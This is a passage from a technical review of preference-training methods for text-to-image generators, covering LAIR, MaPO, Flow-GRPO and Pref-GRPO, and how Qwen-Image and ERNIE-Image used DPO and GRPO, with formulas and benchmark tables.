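The first term is the picture's share of the total, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the best picture dominates. Subtracting 1/N makes the weights add up to zero, so pictures above the list's baseline get positive weights and the others get negative ones. With sᵢ for the fall in picture i's denoising error relative to the reference model, the loss is

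L = −Σ wᵢ · sᵢ + (λ/N) · Σ sᵢ²

The first sum rewards improvement on the better pictures and deterioration on the worse ones. The second penalizes large changes of either kind. Setting the derivative to zero gives a finite target for every picture:

sᵢ = N · wᵢ / (2λ)

For three pictures with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weights are 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. With λ = 1, the targets are 0.50, −0.13 and −0.36. In LAIR, pushing the error on the worst picture past its target raises the loss, whereas DPO sets no such targets. The penalty strength λ needs careful tuning, since in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 all five automatic scores fell when it was five times larger or smaller.

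Using lists of more than two pictures made little difference. On 100 prompts, training with lists of up to 30 pictures gave a PickScore of 21.95 and an ImageReward score of 0.75, compared with 21.89 and 0.72 for lists of two.

In another test, on all of PartiPrompts, full LAIR reached an ImageReward score of 0.81. The score was 0.78 when Wang and colleagues kept only the identity of each list's best picture, and 0.58 when they kept the full order but spaced the pictures evenly. Knowing which picture is clearly best provides most of the benefit, and the exact scores add a little. Spacing the pictures evenly seems to do harm by giving too much credit to those in the middle of the list.

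LAIR needs two predictions for every picture, so a list of 30 pictures takes 60 predictions. Wang and colleagues cut the maximum list length to 10 for SDXL to save memory. Training took about 24 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 140 for SDXL. The method also depends on PickScore, though it tolerates some error in the scores. When Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, the trained model's ImageReward score fell only from 0.81 to 0.70. They report no human ratings.

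### Training without a reference model

The reference model keeps a generator from drifting, but it can also impede learning. In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) call the gap between the pictures in the preference data and those the reference model produces "reference mismatch". They estimated it for five tasks by comparing the two sets of pictures with DINOv2, a network that measures visual similarity. The mismatch was smallest for general preferences and largest for personalization, where a generator learns to draw a particular dog or object from a few photographs. It was nearly as large for learning a new style.

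Lowering β seems an obvious remedy, because it weakens the tie to the reference model. Hong and colleagues argue that this often damages the pictures instead. Their method, margin-aware preference optimization (MaPO), removes the reference model from the loss:

L = e(x_w) + (1/β) · M

M = −log σ(φ(e(x_w)) − φ(e(x_l)))

φ(e) = (e / (exp(e) − 1))^β

The term e(x_w) is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred picture. M pushes the generator toward a lower error on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. The function φ turns an error into a score between 0 and 1, and smaller errors get higher scores. Because the score is bounded, the generator can't keep lowering the loss by making the rejected picture's error ever larger. β has a different role here because there is no reference model to depart from.

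With β = 10 and the errors from the earlier examples, 0.105 on the preferred picture and 0.120 on the rejected one, MaPO's scores are 0.59 and 0.55. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of about 1.15 on lowering the preferred picture's error and 0.14 on raising the rejected picture's. In Diffusion-DPO the two weights are equal. MaPO is therefore mostly supervised fine-tuning with a mild push away from the rejected picture, and that push weakens as β grows.

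This design suits learning a new style. In the Van Gogh experiment, supervised fine-tuning taught the style far better than Diffusion-DPO did. Hong and colleagues trained SDXL on 5,000 pairs whose preferred pictures were cartoons. The model trained with MaPO learned to draw landscapes as cartoons, while the one trained with Diffusion-DPO on the same pairs did not render the style properly. They ran similar tests for safe content and for the depiction of East Asian people. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO increased with the mismatch. It was smallest for the depiction of people, larger for safety and largest for style.

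The comparison covers only three tasks, which differ in more than mismatch. MaPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on style, so the supervised term doesn't explain all of its advantage. But the comparison doesn't include a version of Diffusion-DPO with that term added, which would show how much removing the reference model contributes. Two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o, judged the results, and they had also helped select the training pictures using the same grading template.

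The personalization results suggest that a reference model does little harm even where the mismatch is largest. MaPO scored 89.5 on similarity to the target object, compared with 89.1 for direct consistency optimization, which keeps a reference model, and 84.7 for DreamBooth, a standard personalization method. MaPO led direct consistency optimization more clearly on matching the prompt, 73.6 to 70.5.

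The evidence on general preferences conflicts. In Hong and colleagues' test on SDXL, MaPO roughly equalled Diffusion-DPO on PickScore and HPSv2.1 and beat it on aesthetics, 6.34 to 6.03. Two other groups tested the released model and confirmed the advantage in aesthetics but not the other results. Kang and colleagues' method won 65% of automatic comparisons against MaPO and 61% against Diffusion-DPO, which implies that MaPO was the weaker opponent, although it won on aesthetics.

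Removing the reference model saves time and memory. On SDXL, MaPO took 14.5% less time than Diffusion-DPO and used 17.5% less memory at the same batch size, and four times as many pairs fit on each processor. But the reference model also helps the generator keep its original abilities. The supervised term trains the generator to imitate the preferred pictures, which could make its output worse when those pictures are worse than its own.

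### A reference model that moves

Kang and colleagues keep the reference model but replace it with the current generator every 16, 32 or 64 training steps. Right after each replacement the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the DPO update is as strong as it was at the start of training, which keeps the generator changing. Linear-DPO also updates the reference model toward the generator, but gradually.

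Replacing it without limit fails. The denoising errors grow, the new reference model contains the damage, and the next round adds more. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how far the reference model has moved from the original generator. Apart from a constant factor, their measure is

D = average of (e_ref(x_w) − e_original(x_w))

D is the rise in error on preferred pictures, which Diffusion-SDPO is also designed to keep from growing. When D passes a threshold, the reference model is frozen for the rest of training. The generator can still change, so the threshold limits this rise only indirectly.

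They also found that the generator learned preferences less accurately at the noisiest steps, where the main shapes form. This fits the concern about using one label for every step. To correct for it, they train on those steps more often and give them a larger scale in the loss.

The table gives scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
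|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 | 27.19 | 0.32 |
| with β cut from 5,000 to 1,000 | 21.26 | 27.16 | 0.23 |
| with five times the learning rate | 19.75 | 24.95 | −0.39 |
| with more weight on noisy steps | 21.10 | 26.57 | 0.16 |
| with a moving reference model | 21.88 | 27.63 | 0.58 |
| with both a moving reference model and more weight on noisy steps | 21.93 | 27.84 | 0.65 |

The moving reference model accounts for most of the gain on all three scores. Lowering β doesn't have the same effect, which supports Hong and colleagues' view that weakening the tie to a fixed reference model can't replace changing the reference. Weighting noisy steps more heavily hurts plain Diffusion-DPO and helps only in combination.

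In automatic comparisons, again with no human judges, the full method beat Diffusion-DPO 67% to 70% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, depending on the prompts, and 61% of the time on SDXL. It needs a third network, because measuring D requires the original generator as well as the current reference model. It also adds two settings to tune, the replacement interval and the threshold.

### Comparisons on equal terms

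None of the papers on TailorPO, PNAPO, LAIR, MaPO and the moving reference model compares the main alternatives using equal data and equal computing. Hong and colleagues matched the data in their style test, but MaPO takes less time per pass. Kang and colleagues retrained Diffusion-DPO on the same data as their own method, but used released models for Diffusion-KTO and MaPO. Lu and colleagues used the same settings for every method, but training Diffusion-DPO took twelve times as long as training PNAPO.

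Wang and colleagues made the widest comparison, generating five pictures with every model for each of the 1,632 PartiPrompts. They trained LAIR themselves and downloaded the other models in the table, so the amount of training differs between models.

| Generator | Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 21.24 | 27.38 | 5.36 | 0.332 | 0.17 |
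| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 21.50 | 27.73 | 5.45 | 0.337 | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-KTO | 21.55 | 28.25 | 5.57 | 0.339 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAIR | 21.99 | 28.60 | 5.67 | 0.349 | 0.81 |
| SDXL | none | 22.43 | 28.43 | 5.81 | 0.356 | 0.78 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 22.69 | 28.94 | 5.82 | 0.365 | 1.07 |
| SDXL | MaPO | 22.40 | 28.61 | 5.96 | 0.354 | 0.87 |
| SDXL | LAIR | 22.77 | 29.20 | 5.85 | 0.366 | 1.10 |

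On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer losses beat Diffusion-DPO by a wide margin. On SDXL, LAIR's lead nearly disappears, even though it learned from PickScore's ratings, and MaPO falls behind Diffusion-DPO on everything except aesthetics. The older generator has much to gain from Pick-a-Pic's pictures, so any loss that trains it more strongly toward the good ones does well. The case for replacing Diffusion-DPO is weak when tuning a stronger generator for general preferences, but better when the generator has to learn a style it can't yet produce.

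## Flow-GRPO and Pref-GRPO, which learn from newly generated images

Pick-a-Pic's pictures are worse than those SDXL already makes, and changing the loss doesn't improve them. Online methods avoid this problem by training on pictures the generator has just made. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was first developed for language models. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and a scoring model rates each one. An update then makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce pictures like those that scored below it. The updated generator makes the next group, so the training pictures change as the generator does.

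*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) was the first paper to apply GRPO to flow-matching image generators. Liu and Liu had earlier adapted DPO to a flow-matching video generator.

### Making a deterministic sampler explore

A flow-matching sampler normally adds no noise while it generates an image, so a trial-and-error method can vary only the starting noise. GRPO also has to compare how probable each step is before and after an update, and estimating those probabilities for a deterministic flow takes a lot of computation.

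Flow-GRPO solves both problems by adding fresh noise at every step while removing a matching amount of old noise. With t running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished picture, a step of length Δ is

x_next = x + (v̂ − σ²/(2(1 − t)) · ε̂) · Δ + σ · √Δ · z

Here v̂ is the predicted velocity, ε̂ = x − t · v̂ is the noise that this velocity implies, z is fresh random noise and σ is its strength. Setting σ to zero gives back the ordinary sampler.

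Removing old noise keeps the distribution of images at each moment the same as it would be without the added randomness. For example, ignoring the velocity, suppose the pixels are pure static with a variance of 1 at t = 0, and σ²Δ = 0.1. Removing old noise shrinks every value by 5%, which lowers the variance to 0.9025. The fresh noise adds 0.1, bringing the variance to 1.0025. The excess of 0.0025 disappears as the steps get shorter.

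The noisy sampler's pictures look the same as the ordinary sampler's at 40 steps, but at 10 steps colours drift and fine details blur. Liu and colleagues still trained on 10-step pictures and used 40 steps for testing. Training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same final score. Blurry pictures are good enough for training because GRPO only compares pictures within a group, and the blur affects all of them.

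Liu and colleagues set the noise level σ to a · √((1 − t)/t), which is large early in generation and falls to zero at the finished picture. Training was slow at a = 0.1 and fastest at about 0.7. Much larger values spoiled the pictures so badly that they all scored zero, and the generator learned nothing.

### From scores to an update

GRPO turns each picture's score r into an advantage, which measures how far the score lies above or below the group's average:

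A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.082, so the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Each noisy step is a draw from a Gaussian, so its probability is easy to calculate. Let ρ be the probability of a recorded step under the current generator, divided by its probability under the generator that made the picture. For every step of every picture, training maximizes

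min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − k, 1 + k) · A) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

When A is positive, raising ρ moves the centre of the step toward the image that the random noise happened to produce, so the generator learns to repeat random results that turned out well. All steps of a picture share one advantage, so training also reinforces a step that harmed a good picture. Diffusion-DPO similarly applies one label at every noise level.

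The clip function limits how much the generator can gain from one batch of pictures. If k is 0.2, the gain stops growing once a good step becomes 1.2 times as probable as before or a bad step becomes 0.8 times as probable.

Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can move the generator far from where it started. The KL term penalizes this total drift. At each sampling step, the generator and the reference model define Gaussians with the same variance, so the KL term equals the squared difference between their velocities, times a factor that depends on the sampling step.

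### Tasks with checkable answers, and taste

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for three tasks, using groups of 24 images. Two of the tasks involve no human preferences and have answers that a program can check.

The first was object composition. An object detector checked whether a picture contained the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. For example, a picture with three giraffes instead of four earned a reward of 0.75. The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, while GPT-4o scored 84%. The score for positions alone rose from 24% to 99%.

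The same detection method supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the generator could have learned to score well with the detector without following prompts more accurately. Other results suggest that it learned more than that. On object types absent from training, the score rose from 64% to 90%. After training on groups of two to four objects, the generator drew groups of five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a different test of composition, its score for objects' 2D positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while its score for textures fell slightly.

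The second task was to draw a sign with given words on it. Text-recognition software transcribed the sign, and the reward was 1 minus the error rate, which is the number of character edits needed to correct the transcription divided by the length of the requested text. Accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. This is an average over characters, so it doesn't mean that 92% of the signs were flawless.

The third experiment trained the model to match human preferences, using PickScore as the reward. The average PickScore on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31, which by itself mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

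Liu and colleagues looked for damage by testing every model, with and without the KL penalty, on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. DeQA is a network that rates technical flaws such as blur. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | Aesthetics | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
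| composition | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| composition | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| text | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| text | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

For the two checkable tasks, the penalty preserved picture quality while barely reducing accuracy, though training took longer. An object detector doesn't measure picture quality, so without the penalty nothing stopped quality from falling. In the PickScore runs, quality scores rose with or without the penalty, but without it different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures.

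Liu and colleagues report no human judgments, so the evidence that people would prefer these pictures is much weaker than the evidence that the generator learned to count.

Checkable rewards can also fail. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) ran Flow-GRPO's text training for longer and found that lettering gradually came to dominate the pictures, until they no longer reflected the rest of the prompt. The reward stayed high because the words were correct.

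### Later versions

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) collects results for Flow-GRPO's successors. All the methods below start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Method | Training steps | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 5,600 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 23.31 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.97 | – | – |
| AWM | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 23.25 |
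| GRPO-Guard | 1,860 | 0.95 | 0.93 | – |
| SuperFlow | 1,846 | 0.80 | 0.84 | – |

TempFlow-GRPO weights early and late steps differently because they affect the picture differently. SuperFlow varies the number of pictures per prompt according to how much their scores vary. Advantage weighted matching (AWM) drops the step probabilities and weights the ordinary flow-matching loss by each picture's advantage. In reported experiments, it trained 8 to 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

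GRPO-Guard fixes a problem with clipping in Flow-GRPO, where the ratio ρ tends to fall below 1 by an amount that varies from step to step. The ratio for good images therefore seldom reaches the upper limit, and clipping fails to restrain the updates that reinforce those images.

Nahim and colleagues warn that these numbers come from separate papers, and that the SuperFlow and GRPO-Guard runs were stopped early to compare progress at equal step counts. A later rerun of the baseline shows that the top scores are weak evidence of which method is better. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) retrained Flow-GRPO without changing the method and got 0.967 on GenEval, 0.958 on text and a PickScore of 24.02. That GenEval score is as good as TempFlow-GRPO's.

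The gains in training speed look better supported. The same paper's own method needed about 700 steps to reach the reward that Flow-GRPO reached after 2,300. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier in training and took 1,150 steps, compared with 1,600 for Flow-GRPO.

### Pref-GRPO and tiny score differences

Over-optimization happens quickly when the reward is a model of human preferences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2 scores. After about 160 steps, the colours in the images became garish, while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

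Wang and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation. Images generated from the same prompt often get nearly equal scores, and the division enlarges the small differences between them. Scores of 0.701, 0.700 and 0.699 give advantages of about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the scoring model's typical error is 0.01, the order of the first group is mostly chance, but it affects the generator's training as strongly as the order of the second.

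Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. A judge model looks at every pair of pictures in the group and picks the better one. A picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

w = wins / (G − 1)

where G is the number of pictures in the group. The paper argues that win rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, which makes the advantages more stable.

But GRPO also normalizes the win rates. Three pictures with win rates of 1, 0.5 and 0 again get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, whether the pictures differ greatly or hardly at all. In this case the wider spread of the win rates doesn't affect the advantages, so any gain must come from a more reliable ordering.

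In larger groups, win rates can also change the spacing between pictures, sometimes for the worse. Normalizing scores of 0.9, 0.701, 0.700 and 0.699 directly gives 1.73, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.59, which correctly treats the last three pictures as nearly equal. The four pictures' win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which normalize to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the tiny differences among the last three become large.

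An experiment in the paper helps separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward's scores and another on win rates calculated from those scores, which rank the pictures in the same order. They trained a third on win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that compares two pictures directly. UniGenBench is the paper's own test of how well pictures follow complicated prompts. Scores on UniGenBench and GenEval are percentages.

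| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| pairwise judge's win rates | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

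On UniGenBench, turning scores into win rates added 0.7 points and changing the judge added another 5.1, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better judgments. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call relative comparison "the key stabilizing factor", because converting the scores largely removed the dark style in their sample pictures. The change in spacing may have helped there, but a few sample pictures are weak evidence.

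It also isn't clear why the pairwise judge did better. Comparing two pictures may be easier than scoring one, or UnifiedReward-Think may be a stronger network. A run using UnifiedReward-Think's scores for single pictures would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

The ordering doesn't have to be perfect. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the judge's decisions, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. Each picture in a group of eight takes part in seven comparisons, so random mistakes partly cancel, though a consistent bias, such as favoring attractive faces, would not.

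A Gemini model graded the images for UniGenBench. On 400 yes-or-no decisions of the kind it made there, it agreed with the majority of human raters 83% of the time, but the raters didn't compare the trained generators' pictures. That comparison would have been useful because PickScore and ImageReward both rose in the HPSv2 run, even though its pictures were oversaturated and followed prompts less well than the original model's.

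*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the diagnosis more directly by changing the normalization while keeping the same scoring models. Its method subtracts the group's mean from each score, raises the difference to a power greater than 1, and divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch instead of the group. With a power of 2, a difference 100 times smaller has 1/10,000 of the influence.

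FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval when trained with their method, compared with 0.54 when trained on the same rewards with DanceGRPO, another early GRPO method for images. This supports the view that normalization does harm. But Liu and colleagues list the untuned FLUX.1-dev at 0.66, so the new method mostly avoided the decline seen with DanceGRPO and barely improved on the original model.

### Compared with offline DPO

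Offline DPO needs far less computation per update than Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO makes 240 network predictions to generate one group of 24 pictures with 10 steps each. The update then needs about 240 more from the generator, with gradients, and 240 from the reference model. Diffusion-DPO needs four predictions per pair and can reuse the same pictures throughout training. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) points out that generating each picture in many steps makes sampling a much heavier burden for image generators than for language models.

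Pref-GRPO takes longer to compute rewards because it judges pictures in pairs. A group of eight pictures has 28 pairs, and judging them raised the reward time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With groups of 16, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

GRPO can train on any prompt, including prompts for tasks where nobody has collected preferences. But it has a greater risk of over-optimization than offline DPO, because the generator trains on its own images. If some of those images score higher than they should, the generator can learn to make more like them. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of images, so it can't search for flaws in the scoring model, but it can still damage the generator by letting its denoising errors grow.

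Direct comparisons of Flow-GRPO and DPO have produced conflicting results. Liu and colleagues ran DPO with the same group size and scoring models as Flow-GRPO, using the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures in each group as the preference pair. Flow-GRPO reached the highest scores on both composition and PickScore. Online DPO, which every 40 steps updated the model that generated its pictures, came second, ahead of offline DPO. But DPO used only two of the 24 pictures in each group, and the comparison measured only how well each method raised the score it trained on.

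Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, also trained on newly generated images without GRPO. Their online method, which is related to DPO, measures improvement against both the reference model and the generator's previous version. It outperformed existing preference-based methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The new images may explain part of this gain, but the method also uses a different loss.

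Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, got a different result with Janus-Pro, which generates pictures as sequences of tokens. They compared GRPO with offline DPO, using the same 5,600 prompts, the same scoring models and four pictures per prompt so that the two methods needed comparable amounts of computation. On T2I-CompBench, the source of the training prompts, Janus-Pro scored 38.6 before this training. Averaged over five rewards, GRPO raised the score to 50.3 and offline DPO raised it to 55.3.

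On GenEval, whose prompts are shorter and simpler, GRPO averaged 79.7 over four rewards and DPO averaged 78.5, compared with 78.0 before training. With HPS or ImageReward as the reward, DPO scored slightly lower than the model did before training. GRPO may generalize better to new kinds of prompts, but the difference is small.

The two studies differ in the type of generator, the group size and the length of training, so neither is conclusive for current image generators. Group size may explain part of the conflict, since keeping only the best and worst pictures discards two from a group of four but 22 from a group of 24.

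Developers can also use both methods, applying each where its data are strongest. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a released model trained with DPO on general-purpose prompts and then with GRPO on text rendering.

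## How Qwen-Image used human preference data

Alibaba's Qwen team also used DPO and then GRPO to train Qwen-Image, an open image generator with 20 billion parameters released in August 2025. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the training. Before DPO, the team did supervised fine-tuning on a set of pictures organized by subject. Annotators helped choose examples that addressed the model's weaknesses, and the pictures had to be clear, bright, detailed and photorealistic.

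The team chose the order of the next two stages mostly to save compute. They used DPO, which needs less compute, for a large round of training, and then GRPO for a small round of finer adjustments. They don't report how many pairs or training steps they used, so "large" and "small" are only relative.

Running DPO before GRPO also makes sense because the images in the DPO pairs probably came from the fine-tuned model, though the team doesn't mention this reason. If GRPO had come first, those images would no longer have matched the model's output.

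### How the pairs were made

For each prompt, the team generated several pictures from different starting noise, and annotators chose the best and the worst, which became the preference pair. These pairs should differ more clearly than the two random pictures Pick-a-Pic showed people, so fewer labels should be nearly random.

Some prompts came with a reference picture showing what the model should produce. If annotators saw a large discrepancy between the reference and the generated pictures, they marked the worst generated picture as rejected, and the reference could then serve as the preferred one. This gives the generator an example better than anything it made itself, much as Du and colleagues did with real footage for their video generator. But a reference picture may also differ from generated ones in ways nobody cares about, such as film grain, and the loss rewards the generator for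 learning those differences too.

For prompts without a reference, annotators could reject all the candidates. The team doesn't explain what happened to prompts whose candidates were all rejected, but presumably they produced no pair. Leaving them out would matter little when every candidate garbles the words on a shop sign, since the generator can't learn to spell from the least garbled one.

StepFun, another Chinese developer, used a scoring model instead of annotators for its 14-billion-parameter generator, described in *NextStep-1* (2025). The fine-tuned model generated 16 candidates for each of about 20,000 prompts, and ImageReward scored them. StepFun drew the preferred picture at random from the top four and the rejected one from the other 12. It made a second set of pairs the same way, but first had the model reason about each prompt and add that reasoning to the prompt. DPO then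 ran for 300 steps, compared with 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning.

The preferred picture has an average rank of 2.5 and the rejected one 10.5, so most pairs differ clearly in score. Only one of the 48 possible pairings puts the fourth-ranked picture against the fifth. Drawing at random may also limit the harm from ImageReward's mistakes, because the top-scoring picture of 16 is especially likely to have been scored too high. Random drawing doesn't help against a consistent bias, which would affect all 16 scores.

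### What Qwen-Image's results can show

The Qwen team tested the model on GenEval before and after the two preference stages.

| Training | One object | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised only | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| with DPO and GRPO | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The largest gain was in placing objects correctly, followed by giving each object the right attributes. The table combines the two stages, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Flow-GRPO achieved a larger gain on GenEval by using an object detector as the reward. A similar reward could explain much of Qwen-Image's improvement, but the team doesn't name the scoring model it used for GRPO. GenEval also doesn't measure whether people like the pictures, which is closer to what the annotators were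 asked to judge.

People judged Qwen-Image on AI Arena, a website where they see two pictures from anonymous models and choose the better one, or declare both good or both bad. The test used about 5,000 prompts and more than 200 evaluators, and each model took part in at least 10,000 comparisons. Qwen-Image came third of six models, 30 points behind Google's Imagen 4 Ultra and more than 30 points ahead of GPT Image 1 and FLUX.1 Kontext. A 30-point lead on the site's Elo rating scale means winning about 54% of direct comparisons.

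This ranking can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the six models differ in training data and design, and the competitors may also have had preference training. Adding a copy of Qwen-Image without DPO and GRPO to the ranking would have helped. It's also unclear whether voters saw the preference-trained version, because the arena ranking lists the model as "Qwen-Image", the name the GenEval table uses for the supervised model.

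The Qwen team also built and ran AI Arena and chose the prompts and competing models. Hiding the models' names keeps evaluators from favouring one, but the prompts could still suit one model better than the others. The team made at least one choice that worked against its own model by leaving out prompts that asked for Chinese text, which Qwen-Image writes well and most of the competitors couldn't write reliably.

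### Qwen's move to online training

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which dropped DPO and used supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Separate scoring models covered visual appeal, faithfulness to the prompt, portraits and two aspects of editing, and all of them were trained on human annotations. The paper illustrates the effect of GRPO with sample pictures and does not explain why DPO was left out.

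A month later, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao et al., 2026) gave measurements from before and after this stage. The arena ratings come from blind votes by users. Qwen-Image-Bench is an automatic test whose judge model was trained on more than 130,000 pictures labeled by 80 professional artists.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena rating, generation | 1,115 | 1,193 |
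| Arena rating, editing | 1,256 | 1,349 |
| Qwen-Image-Bench, overall | 55.23 | 57.84 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 |
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 |
| Faithfulness to the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 |

The arena results are much better evidence than the first Qwen-Image's third place because they compare the same model with and without the training. The gains correspond to the trained model winning about 61% of direct comparisons for generation and 63% for editing. On the automatic test, aesthetics improved least, even though one of the scoring models was trained to reward it.

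These figures cover the whole procedure, including a final step that merges two models. Xu and colleagues trained one copy to generate pictures and another to edit them, then trained a single model to predict the same velocities as whichever copy suited the task. They report that this worked better than training one model on both tasks at once, but their evidence is sample pictures.

They also describe several failures. When they trained on all 40 sampling steps, the generator learned to exploit the scoring models and its pictures deteriorated within a few rounds. They therefore trained on only some of the steps, mostly the noisiest ones, when the layout of the picture forms.

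The final version uses guidance, the setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, to generate the training pictures but not to calculate the update. Using it for both made the pictures collapse. Using it for neither raised the scores, but the model gradually lost the ability to produce artistic styles and celebrities' faces.

To save computation, Xu and colleagues also discarded prompts for which the model's pictures all received similar scores. This should also reduce the problem that Pref-GRPO was designed to solve, in which normalization magnifies tiny, unreliable score differences. However, the filter runs before training, and the scores can bunch together later as the generator changes.

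Alibaba released a third generation, Qwen-Image-3.0, in July 2026. The news report *阿里千问发布 Qwen-Image-3.0* (陈, 2026) covers features such as longer prompts and text in 12 languages, but not the model's training.

### DPO with anchors

Some released generators still use DPO. Wu and colleagues list both DPO and GRPO as current practice in their survey, and Baidu used DPO for ERNIE-Image in 2026. According to *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, a few DPO steps are enough when the generator and the scoring model are already strong, and stopping early limits over-optimization.

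Baidu's loss adds two anchor terms to the flow-matching form of Diffusion-DPO, to keep the errors from growing:

L = L_DPO + 0.35 · e(x_w) + 0.15 · e(x_l)

With β set to 0.05, the DPO part of the loss pushes the rejected picture's error up with a weight of at most 0.05, while the last term pulls it down with a weight of 0.15. Taken literally, the loss therefore trains the generator to imitate both pictures. At the start of training, the combined weights are 0.375 for the preferred picture and 0.125 for the rejected one, which is closer to weighted supervised fine-tuning than to ordinary DPO. The balance would be different if the training code scales the errors in the two parts differently, which the published formula doesn't indicate.

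Baidu had people judge the finished models in a blind test on prompts based on user feedback. ERNIE-Image came second of nine, behind Google's Nano Banana 2.0. Like Qwen-Image's arena result, this ranking compares whole models, so it doesn't show what DPO added.

### Who labels, and how

Developers disclose little about their annotators. Baidu describes its DPO data only as high-quality and human-annotated, and the Qwen reports don't give the number or background of the people who labeled the training data.

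Baidu reports much more about the annotators for a separate aesthetic scoring model, which it used to select training pictures. They had backgrounds in fine arts, design and photography, and had to pass a test of aesthetic judgment. Baidu found that people differ considerably in this ability and that training alone doesn't reliably improve it. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' judgments on a test set of 1,000 pictures, compared with 0.45 for the best existing model. Since people with the same kind of background labeled the test set, the correlation measures agreement with trained artists, who may not share the general public's taste.

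These annotators compared two pictures at a time because Baidu found that people who rate pictures on a scale gradually shift their standards, even within one session. To reduce the number of comparisons, Baidu used a Swiss-system tournament, in which each round pairs pictures with similar records so far. Each annotator completed a separate tournament because mixing several people's standards in one had made the results inconsistent.

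Xu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They trained two scoring models from the same kind of network, one on preference pairs and the other on ratings from 1 to 5, and used each to train a generator. The second model assigns a probability to each rating and averages the ratings weighted by those probabilities, so 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 gives a score of 4.4. In their sample pictures, the generator trained with the ratings model produced finer textures and fewer flaws. They argue that ratings record how good each picture is, which preference pairs leave out.

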